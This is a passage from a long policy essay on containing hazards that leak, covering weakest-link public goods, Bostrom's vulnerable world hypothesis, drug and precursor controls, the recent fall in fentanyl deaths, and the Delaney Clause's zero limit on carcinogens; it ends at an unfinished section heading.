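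Barrett applied these categories to global problems in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails to eliminate it can undo the work of all the others. Drug resistance is another, because careless prescribing anywhere can breed resistant germs that spread worldwide. Knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good. The United States developed it for itself, and the rest of the world now uses it.

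Barrett was less optimistic than Hirshleifer's result might suggest. A pathogen released in one country would threaten every other, but each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own precautions and can't count on others to take theirs. He therefore expected governments to spend less on preventing a bioterrorist attack and more on limiting its damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

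Some weak links also lack the means to do better. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that certain countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating, more than the whole international programme had cost. Even so, donors were slow to pay, and the team that led the campaign later described the gap between success and failure as "a narrow one".

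The weakest-link rule fits deliberate attacks especially well. Suppose three countries catch 99, 95 and 40 percent of attempts to steal a pathogen. Thieves who can choose will go to the third country, so its rate determines how safe the world is, and raising the first country's rate to 99.9 percent would not help.

Accidents can happen at any laboratory, whereas thieves can choose the one with the worst locks. If laboratories in the three countries have yearly accident risks of 1, 2 and 10 percent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90), or about 13 percent. Any country can lower that total by becoming more careful, though the one with the highest risk can lower it most. If that country cut its own risk to 2 percent, the total would fall to about 5 percent. A country with good safeguards therefore has some reason to improve them further against accidents,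 but to prevent theft it would do better to pay for locks in the country with the worst ones.

### Leaks that nobody can take back

Nobody can recall a published recipe for a weapon the way a drug company can recall a faulty batch of pills. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Irreversibility makes a leak worse because the harm continues after people notice the mistake. It also gives governments a reason to be strict before they know how dangerous a technology is.

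Suppose a new organism is equally likely to be useful, with a value of 100 units, or harmful, with a permanent loss of 60. Releasing it now has an expected value of 20 units (half of 100 minus half of 60). A year of testing would reduce the total value by 10 units but reveal which kind it is, so people could release it only if it were useful. Testing first has an expected value of 40 units (half of 100, minus 10), so it is better to wait.

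Now suppose that people could recall the organism after a year, by which time it would have done only 5 units of harm. The expected value of releasing it immediately rises to 47.5 units, which is better than waiting. The organism is as likely to be harmful as before, but people can now release it to find out and recall it if it is.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI. Some politicians and companies want to drop safety rules so that their country can get ahead. Abiri replies that any lead would be short, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Deploying a system that nobody can control, by contrast, would in Abiri's view be "a button we cannot un-push", so the risk would outlast the lead.

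This argument supports strict control while people are still learning, and it gets weaker if they learn nothing by waiting. Restraint can also do irreversible harm. Some patients may die while regulators test a drug that could have saved them, and Bostrom thinks that halting all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it, and the *vulnerable world hypothesis* is roughly that the urn contains at least one. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the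 hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

His best-known example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known this in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. For technologies of this kind, his argument has four premises:

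1. If research continues, it will at some point give individuals or small groups an easy means of mass destruction.
2. Some of the people who could use it will want to, even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
3. Ordinary controls won't stop them all. Secrets get out or other scientists rediscover them, nobody can remove glass and metal from the world, and threats don't deter people who are willing to die.
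4. States can't currently watch their populations closely enough to catch every attempt, and no global authority can compel a reluctant state to try.

He concludes that civilization would almost certainly be devastated unless governments gained both policing that could stop such attempts in advance with extremely high reliability and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

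The policing must be more reliable when a single success can do more harm. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people each tried once, there would be 8,000 attempts, and police who caught 99 percent would miss 80. With easy nukes, that might mean 80 ruined cities, which would be horrifying but far better than 8,000 explosions. If a single success could kill billions, catching 99 percent would be far from enough. To keep the chance of any success to 1 percent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

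Bostrom takes into account how much harm a single success would do. He imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If it is a bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He also describes a version of global warming much worse than the real one, in which ordinary people's emissions add up to a catastrophe. In that case, he says, it would be tolerable for a few polluters to escape control, because the damage builds slowly and governments can hold them to account afterwards.

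To show what reliable policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they come in, and officers look at anything suspicious. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output.

### Tyranny, feasibility and error

A government with these powers could use them to stay in office forever. Bostrom accepts that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times may be safer than one built in a panic after an attack.

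These replies help but don't settle the matter, because lasting tyranny is also a catastrophe that a single failure may cause. The formula for accumulating risk applies to it too. If a surveillance system had a 1 percent chance each year of being taken over by a dictator who could never be removed, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 percent. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the trade is worth making, and says his paper leaves out most of the considerations against it.

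Feasibility is a more serious problem for the argument than its cost estimate suggests. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom cites this as a reason not to rely on countries cooperating once a danger appears. He adds that the warning time for a black ball could be hours or days, so a surveillance system would have to exist already. But voters have the least reason to accept such a system before the danger is visible. And if some states refuse, or the system catches only 99 percent of attempts, the world might lose most of the freedom that perfect surveillance would take away and still be exposed to the single-release hazards that were meant to justify it.

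The system would also flag far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are so rare. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. That might be acceptable if an officer only asked them a few questions, but it would be intolerable if the state locked them up. Even so, Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

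The hypothesis itself may be wrong. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which it is extremely unlikely that any technology would make our destruction nearly inevitable, even without new powers of control. He argues that we can't decide between them from physics alone, since a germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that the order of inventions matters, since a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield came first. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin that no defence could stop, and that the only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to them.

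I think premise 2 is the hardest of the four to deny.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Premises 1 and 3 depend on inventions and defences nobody can yet foresee, so Bostrom would start with partial measures in the most worrying fields, such as background checks for laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials and stricter checks on buyers of biotechnology supplies. He warns that the protection these measures offer may be temporary.

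### Which hazards need near-perfect control

A hazard needs near-perfect control when a single escape could do catastrophic harm and nobody could reverse it or defend against it in time. An engineered pathogen that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects would qualify, but a stolen can of solvent would not. A hazard that reproduces qualifies only if the available controls can't bring *R* below 1 before the damage becomes catastrophic. People who want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, generally put it in this class.

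To classify a hazard, a regulator has to know how much harm the next leak would do, whether that harm depends on crossing a threshold, and whether the hazard copies itself faster than anyone can detect it. The regulator also has to know how many people could release it, whether any of them would want to, and what defences will exist by then. The number of past leaks helps answer few of these questions. For example, a laboratory's spills may have been harmless for 30 years because the germs it handled were harmless.

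Experts can also be wrong about the harm function. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The range covered the uncertainties they knew about, but they had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

Treating an ordinary hazard as a single-release one wastes money and restricts people needlessly, but a government can usually relax the rule later. The opposite mistake may be irreversible. This favours strict temporary control of a hazard that might plausibly be a single-release one, especially when research could soon settle the question. It is a much weaker argument for permanent surveillance, which may be just as hard to undo.

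## Controlled drugs: licensed supply, diversion and illegal manufacture

The harm from heroin or fentanyl grows roughly with the amount people take, so controls can reduce harm even if some of the supply gets past them. But many users will pay high prices, and smugglers and illegal chemists look for a way around each new rule.

### How the legal system works

Nearly every country has joined the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that covers opium, morphine, heroin, cocaine, cannabis and newer drugs such as fentanyl. Its members agree to limit these drugs to medical and scientific purposes. The treaty's second aim is for governments to make enough of them available for medical use, which the preamble calls "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering."

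The system works in five steps:

1. **Estimates.** Each government tells the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of independent experts, how much of each drug its patients and laboratories will need next year. If a government sends no estimate, the Board makes one for it.
2. **A ceiling.** The amount a country makes and imports may not exceed what it needs for medicine and research, for making other drugs, for export and for approved additions to its stocks.
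3. **Licences.** Only state enterprises and firms with a licence may make, trade or distribute the drugs.
4. **Permits for each shipment.** The importing government issues a certificate, and the exporting government must see it before it lets the shipment leave. The importing government then reports how much arrived.
5. **Records.** Manufacturers, traders and hospitals record what they acquire and what they pass on, and keep the records for at least two years.

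Suppose a country needs 100 kilograms of morphine for its patients, exports 40 and adds 10 to its stocks. It may make and import a total of 150 kilograms. If it does, and hospital and pharmacy records account for only 80 of the 100 kilograms meant for patients, inspectors know that 20 kilograms are missing and roughly where to look.

The United States also sets production quotas. Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides how many kilograms of each tightly controlled drug the country may make and divides the total among manufacturers. Two later treaties extended international control to other drugs, such as amphetamines and sedatives (1971), and to the chemicals that illegal manufacturers need (1988).

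The Board finds very little diversion from international shipments. Drugs are less well accounted for near the patient, where millions of people handle small amounts. The system also fails to catch overprescribing, because it sets limits on supply using estimates of medical need, and these estimates forecast what doctors will prescribe. If doctors prescribe far too much, the limits rise and the excess supply is legal.

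### Diversion and illegal manufacture

That happened in the United States. From the late 1990s, drug companies promoted strong opioids for long-term pain, and doctors prescribed them much more freely. The DEA more than quadrupled its quota for oxycodone, one of the main painkillers, between 2002 and 2013. Some patients sold leftover pills or gave them to relatives. Others collected prescriptions from several doctors, and clinics known as "pill mills" sold prescriptions to almost anyone who paid. All of this was diversion, but many people became addicted to pills they took exactly as prescribed, so perfect containment of the legal supply would not have protected them.

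Governments and doctors eventually cut back on prescribing, and the maker of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, made its pills harder to crush and inject. Deaths then shifted to heroin and later to fentanyl, which SHADAC's *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years* links partly to those two changes. Some people who had lost a supply of known strength switched to one of unknown strength, an especially harmful form of displacement. The cutbacks may still have been justified, because they also kept many new patients from becoming addicted. But anyone who counted only diverted pills would have judged them a success while total deaths rose.

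Most fentanyl on American streets was never part of the legal supply. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to Congress by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), gives official figures showing that Chinese firms legally made about 85 kilograms of fentanyl-type drugs for medicine in 2023 and exported under 10 kilograms, none of it to North America. If those figures are right, tracing every legal gram would have prevented hardly any American deaths. Criminal groups in Mexico were making the drug themselves, but they bought many of the chemicals they needed from legal factories.

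### Cutting off the ingredients

A *precursor* is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug. Ephedrine, a decongestant, is a precursor of methamphetamine. Other chemicals, such as the potassium permanganate used to make cocaine, are needed for production but don't end up in the drug. Governments regulate both kinds, usually by making sellers register, keep records and report suspicious orders. Illegal manufacturers who can't buy a chemical legally have to smuggle it, steal it, find a substitute or stop. Any of these should make the drug scarcer for a while, leading dealers to raise the price or dilute what they sell.

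In the best-known case, US authorities in 1995 shut down one of the few large ephedrine suppliers that methamphetamine makers depended on. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. The paper found no substantial drop in property or violent crime.

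The market then recovered, with the price back at its original level within four months and purity, admissions and arrests close to theirs within 18. Judging the closure only by that end point would miss the admissions it prevented in the meantime. If admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the closure prevented as many as would normally occur in four and a half months, which is a large benefit from closing one company.

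Stricter rules for ordinary shoppers had a smaller effect. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain ephedrine or the similar drug pseudoephedrine. Pharmacies had to limit how much each customer bought, and most states also required customers to show identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that had a new law with states that did not yet have one. It estimates that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. Domestic production fell by less, about 25 percent, because most of the laboratories that disappeared were small.

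They found no change in the price, in arrests, or in how often workers and hospital patients tested positive. Imports from Mexico had probably filled the gap. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found much the same in Mississippi, which made the medicines available only on prescription. Small laboratories became rarer, but the price didn't change. Reducing the number of laboratories is still worthwhile, because they catch fire and leave toxic waste in people's homes. But the restrictions did little to reduce addiction, and they inconvenienced people with colds.

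### What the precursor studies add up to

At Cardiff University, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The results vary enormously:

| Intervention | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US law on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Heroin price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
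| Closure of a US supplier, 1995 | Methamphetamine hospital admissions down 50% | About 18 months |
| US rule on sodium permanganate, 2006 | Past-year cocaine use down 32% | At least 8 years |
| Closure of a Mexican supplier, 2007 | Methamphetamine treatment admissions in Mexico down 56% | About a year |
| US rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride (a heroin chemical), 2005 | No change found | – |
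| Czech limits on methamphetamine precursors, 2009 | No fall found in arrests or poisonings | – |

The effective measures removed an ingredient that large producers needed and could not quickly replace. The ineffective ones tended to cover chemicals producers weren't using, target small laboratories, or leave another source open. Czech traffickers, for example, bought their chemicals in neighbouring countries with looser rules. Methamphetamine markets recovered fastest, probably because their producers can change recipes or move laboratories more easily than cocaine and heroin producers can.

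Giommoni and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, who estimate that precursor controls in the United States more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine there. Buyers then switched to Mexican supplies, which cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the effect on prices. Freylejer and Orr still find that prices rose by 30 to 55 percent. Dobkin and his co-authors found no increase, though they agree that imports replaced much of the lost production.

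One measure that halves hospital admissions can be worth more than a dozen inexpensive failures cost, so 14 out of 37 should not be read as a success rate of 38 percent. The 14 may also include some double counting. The review lists both the 1995 closure and a federal law that took effect that August as successes, and credits each with what is probably the same fall in methamphetamine purity, of about 70 percentage points.

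Much of the favourable evidence also comes from one team, led by James K. Cunningham (not the Cunningham of the Mississippi study). Giommoni (2024) reviewed twelve of the team's papers in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* and found several weaknesses. The team sometimes assumed that a rule would work at once, without explaining why, and sometimes ignored other reasons for a sudden change in the market. Similar rules also had very different effects. Giommoni suggests checking the most surprising result against other countries. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the permanganate rule cut American cocaine use by a third for years, cocaine should have become scarcer elsewhere too.

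None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, and the most recent intervention they examine dates from 2010. Since then, chemists have begun to make "designer precursors", chemicals that often have no legal use and exist only to get around the list of controlled ones.

### The fentanyl supply shock

Fentanyl is so strong that a small parcel can supply many users, which makes it much harder to intercept than heroin. Until 2019, Chinese sellers mailed a lot of it directly to American buyers. That year, China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so chemists could no longer evade the law by slightly altering the molecule. The direct trade shrank, but Chinese firms instead sold precursors to Mexican groups, which made the fentanyl themselves. American overdose deaths kept rising, so the rule looked futile.

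Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, Science, 2026). Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third, or over 25,000 deaths a year. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues think a major disruption in the illegal trade was responsible for much of the fall, and that Chinese government action may have caused the disruption.

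Their evidence comes from several places, which Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, describes in detail:

- **Purity.** Fentanyl powder seized by American police was about 25 percent pure in early 2023 and about 11 percent pure at the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute a drug instead of raising its price. The purity of pills also tracked the death rate closely.
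- **Seizures.** The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Police could have been trying less hard, but fentanyl was such a prominent political issue that the authors doubt it.
- **Users' own reports.** From July 2023, people on the online forum Reddit increasingly complained of a fentanyl "drought". There were so many complaints that moderators banned the subject for a time, and mentions surged again when they lifted the ban. Keith Humphreys, one of the authors, puts the increase at 14-fold in OPB's *How Biden made big gains battling street fentanyl* (2026).
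- **Canada.** Opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, as did ambulance calls and hospital admissions.

Deaths fell in the US and Canada at about the same time, and this comparison helps most in narrowing down the cause. Americans mostly use fentanyl from Mexico, whereas Canadian groups make their own, so a fight between Mexican cartels or a crackdown at the US border should have had little effect on Canada. Canada also has quite different policies on drug use and treatment. But Mexican and Canadian producers both rely on precursors from China, so a shortage of Chinese chemicals could explain the fall in both countries.

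China tightened control after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to act against chemical suppliers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reports that the authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict some 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy says the government had closed 286 companies by August 2025, and the DEA found that some suppliers had become wary of selling to foreigners. But enforcement was patchy. An employee of one manufacturer in Hubei told the newspaper that customers in Mexico could still buy controlled chemicals and that "it's not much trouble to do that."

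### Doubts about the Chinese explanation

The biggest problem is that deaths and purity began to fall months before the November summit. Humphreys suggests that China had quietly started its crackdown earlier. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at the Brookings Institution, finds this unlikely, because relations with Washington were bad at the time and Beijing would have wanted to advertise what it was doing.

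Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, objects that there was no single turning point to explain. In *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026), he shows that the overdose death rate peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in another 20 before the middle of 2023. A shortage that began in the summer of 2023 can't have caused those peaks. He also points to changes in behaviour, with fewer people starting to use fentanyl and many users cutting back or no longer using it alone. But his figures also show that deaths slowed most sharply in every region in 2024, when the shortage was at its worst. Perhaps deaths were already falling slowly in much of the country and the shortage made them fall faster.

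Other critics emphasise the pandemic. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, whose view is reported by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, see the years after 2020 as a temporary surge in deaths above a long upward trend, and think deaths were bound to come back down. Many of the people at highest risk had also died, which left fewer to die later. Burke and Jalal don't rule out a supply shock as another cause. The researchers behind the Science paper reply that deaths began to fall too late for the end of the pandemic to be the main reason.

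Rival explanations listed by Brookings also include the wider supply of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and of buprenorphine, which treats addiction. Peter Reuter, another of the paper's authors, argues in an interview with EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that naloxone can't account for a drop of this size. He also sees little sign that demand fell, because fentanyl did not become cheaper. Neither point rules out a smaller contribution from treatment and naloxone.

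Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker fentanyl isn't necessarily scarcer, since dealers might sell as many bags as before with less of the drug in each. This matters more for explaining the drop in deaths than for the drop itself, because a user who buys the same bag with half the fentanyl in it is still less likely to die. Reddit users, as the paper acknowledges, are not typical of people who take fentanyl.

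More recent evidence strengthens the link between potency and deaths. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2026) covers urine tests from people in treatment for addiction. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. In the West they fell by 59 percent up to the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 percent, to about 50 percent above where they had started. Deaths rose in several western states from late 2024, as fentanyl there was getting stronger.

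The western reversal also complicates the Chinese explanation. A shortage of ingredients should have affected the whole country, yet fentanyl in one region was getting stronger again within two years. Dealers there had largely switched from counterfeit pills to powder, which tends to be more potent. Either producers had found new chemicals and sent the fentanyl made from them west first, or regional markets differ for reasons that have little to do with China. Nationally, overdose deaths were still falling, by 12 percent in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

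A supply shock very probably saved many lives, and Chinese controls may well have contributed to it. Liu reaches a similar view and warns against treating the Chinese role as settled. If the shock had another cause, it shows that a partial loss of supply can save lives, but not that governments know how to cause one. Yet even if Chinese controls caused only a tenth of the fall in deaths, they prevented around 2,500 deaths a year while chemicals continued to leak.

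Nobody knows how long the benefit will last. *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026) notes that the decline has already outlasted experts' expectations. Producers could buy chemicals in India or turn to nitazenes, a different family of very strong opioids that toxicologists are finding more often. Use of other drugs could also rise. When Australia's heroin supply dried up around 2000, opioid overdose deaths fell by 60 percent, but methamphetamine use rose. Reuter still thinks a fair analysis would show substantial benefits.

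### A drug-free world and 331 million users

In June 1998 the United Nations General Assembly held a special session under the slogan "A drug-free world: we can do it". Governments set 2008 as the deadline for eliminating or significantly reducing the illegal growing of coca, cannabis and opium poppy. They missed it, and in 2009 they set similar goals for 2019.

By the standard of perfect containment, drug control has failed badly. An estimated 331 million people used an illegal drug in 2024, 34 percent more than in 2014, according to *Global extent of drug use* from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) also counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, 118 of which had never appeared before.

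The 34 percent overstates how much more common drug use has become. The share of people aged 15 to 64 who use drugs rose by about 20 percent, from 5.2 to 6.2 percent. Population growth alone would have raised the number of users from about 247 million to 276 million, roughly a third of the increase. A presenter at a United Nations briefing on the report said better data also explained part of the rise. Countries that once reported too little data, or none, now add users to the total who may have been there all along.

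These figures also don't show how many people would use drugs if governments stopped controlling them. Well over a billion people use tobacco, which is legal almost everywhere. The comparison is crude, because tobacco doesn't intoxicate people and has a different history, but it suggests that the drug trade could reach more than 331 million people. Prescription opioids in the United States provide better evidence. Use and deaths rose together when companies could supply strong opioids legally and promote them heavily.

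### The charge of systemic failure

The International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of campaign groups, criticises drug controls for more than missing their targets. Its *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) describes a drug market "as resilient, adaptable and profitable as ever" and blames prohibition for serious human rights abuses. On this view, the controls do more damage than they prevent.

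Punishment is the easiest part of that damage to count. UNODC estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two-thirds of them for use or possession. Courts convicted around 2.2 million, and earlier UN estimates suggest that about one prisoner in five worldwide is serving time for a drug offence. Only one in 12 people with a drug use disorder gets treatment, though treatment may be a better use of money than enforcement. In 1994, Peter Rydell and Susan Everingham of the research institute RAND calculated that a dollar spent on domestic enforcement against cocaine saved society 52 cents, while a dollar spent on treatment saved $7.46 (quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Economics of Drugs, Drug Policies, and the Drug War*). The exact figures mean little now, because they come from an old model of one drug in one country, but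 the gap between them was very wide.

Violence is harder to attribute. Illegal traders can't take disputes to court, so some of them settle them with guns. Homicides in Mexico roughly tripled between 2007 and 2011, after the government sent the army against trafficking groups. Not all of those killings were about drugs, and weak courts and corrupt police made the fighting worse. Still, an estimate of the benefits of American drug control is incomplete if it leaves out deaths in Mexico.

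These are strong arguments against jailing people for possession and against some military campaigns, but much weaker ones against making doctors keep records or controlling precursors, which mostly means extra paperwork for chemical companies. Closing an ephedrine supplier didn't require the police to arrest any users. A government could abolish prison sentences for possession and keep all the rules that the Cardiff review found effective. "Drug control" is a bundle of policies, and some may be worthwhile even if others do more harm than good.

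The legal supply system also fails to get opioids to many patients who need them. Low-income countries receive far less than 1 percent of the world's medical opioids, so large numbers of people there die of cancer without morphine, an old and cheap drug. Poverty, a shortage of trained doctors and strict rules all contribute. After India passed a severe narcotics law in 1985, hospitals needed several licences from different offices to buy morphine, and a mistake could mean prison. Within about a dozen years, the country's medical use of morphine had fallen by more than 90 percent. With so little morphine in hospitals, little could be diverted, but patients were left in agony. India's parliament simplified the licences in 2014.

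## Toxic chemicals: legal limits set above zero

In the 1950s the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer, setting their legal limit at zero. It saw no loss in this comparable to the obvious harm to patients when a law cuts the supply of morphine almost to zero. The ban is the closest chemical law has come to adopting premise 2, that a rule which permits leaks has failed.

### The Delaney Clause

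Since 1958, US law has allowed a food additive only if the evidence shows that it is safe. The law's *Delaney Clause* adds that no additive is safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress applied the same rule to colourings in 1960. The clause is named after Congressman James Delaney, who objected when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, remain in food. He said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked," as quoted in a 1992 appeals court judgment, the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly*.

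Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, made the scientific case for zero. He told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer, and he promised to ask for more discretion if scientists ever learned how. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) quotes his evidence at length and suggests that Congress also chose the strict rule because it thought colourings had little value; Delaney said they had none "except so-called eye appeal."

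Even if no dose is perfectly safe, some doses may be too small to matter. Flemming's argument was strong in 1960 because scientists could not confidently estimate the risk from a small dose. It weakened as they learned to make rough estimates.

Zero also became harder to achieve as instruments improved. The law counts a substance as an additive if people can reasonably expect it to end up in food, and traces of any packaging will pass into the food inside. In the 1950s chemists generally measured such traces in parts per million, but by the 1980s they could often find parts per billion. If a bottle releases five parts per billion of a carcinogen into a drink, only the newer test will detect it.

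Scientists were also testing more substances. A cosmetics trade association told the D.C. Circuit that known human carcinogens had risen from four in 1958 to 37 in 1978, and that more than 500 substances, including vitamins C and D, caused cancer in animals. Regulators did have some leeway under the clause. In 1984 another court let the FDA approve a dye, Green No. 5, that contained traces of a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

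### Two courts refuse an exception for trivial risks

In 1986 the FDA tried to go further by approving two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed to exempt anything with a risk below one in a million.

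To show how small a one-in-a-million lifetime risk is, the D.C. Circuit compared it with eating one peanut every 250 days, if the peanut contained the permitted level of a natural mould toxin. Spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington, carries about the same risk. The judges agreed that the dyes were harmless for practical purposes but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance." Congress had given the agency discretion over every other hazard in colourings but had deliberately withheld it for cancer.

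The court also noticed that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a cancer-causing dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. This displacement would double the risk, yet the second dye could be legal because the zero standard applied only to cancer.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could set a *tolerance*, a legal limit above zero, for a cancer-causing pesticide on raw crops. The tolerance also covered processed food unless processing concentrated the residue, as when grapes dry into raisins. The concentrated residue counted as an additive, so the Delaney Clause applied. EPA had approved four such pesticides before it knew they caused cancer. In 1988 it decided to leave them approved because it considered the risk negligible.

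The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in *Les v. Reilly*. EPA cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that concentration during processing had little to do with actual risk, so the clause could remove a safer pesticide and leave a more dangerous one on sale. The judges replied that only Congress could change the scheme. After the Supreme Court let the ruling stand, EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. The ruling could also affect fresh produce. GAO, Congress's audit agency, described an EPA policy of cancelling the raw-food tolerance of any pesticide that could not get one for processed food.

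### A reasonable certainty of no harm

In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the legal category of food additives and created one standard for raw and processed food. EPA may now set a tolerance if there is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" to the residue. Aggregate exposure includes exposure through food, drinking water and household use.

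For harms other than cancer, regulators usually start with the largest dose that has no visible effect on animals. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The 1996 law adds another factor of ten for children unless reliable data support a different one. If the starting dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, the limit for a child would be 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. EPA then estimates how much people take in from all sources and compares the total with the limit. For pesticides that cause cancer, it has generally treated a lifetime risk of about one in a million as negligible.

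The new standard allows some residues that a zero limit would prohibit, but is stricter in other ways. EPA must explicitly protect infants and children, and consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Checking only whether each processed food contained a carcinogen would miss both kinds of risk.

The Delaney Clause is still in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* points out, although newspapers reported that the law had abolished it. The clause still applies to colourings and to food additives other than pesticide residues. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* describes how the clause forced the FDA to ban several artificial flavours that the agency had just explained were harmless at the levels people ate.

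In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow. Food Safety Magazine (2025) reports that the FDA acted because of the Delaney Clause and said the evidence did not show a risk to people at permitted levels. The FDA had banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 but left it legal in food for another 35 years, so the clause's zero limit did not lead to prompt enforcement.

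The FDA still applies the clause. In November 2026 it cited the clause when it withdrew permission for methylene chloride, a solvent, in the inks that mark fruit and vegetables. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026), the withdrawal takes effect on January 11, 2027. Inks for fruit can use other solvents, and a limit of zero is easiest to defend when, as here, nobody loses much by giving up the product.

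### Benzene and the meaning of "safe"

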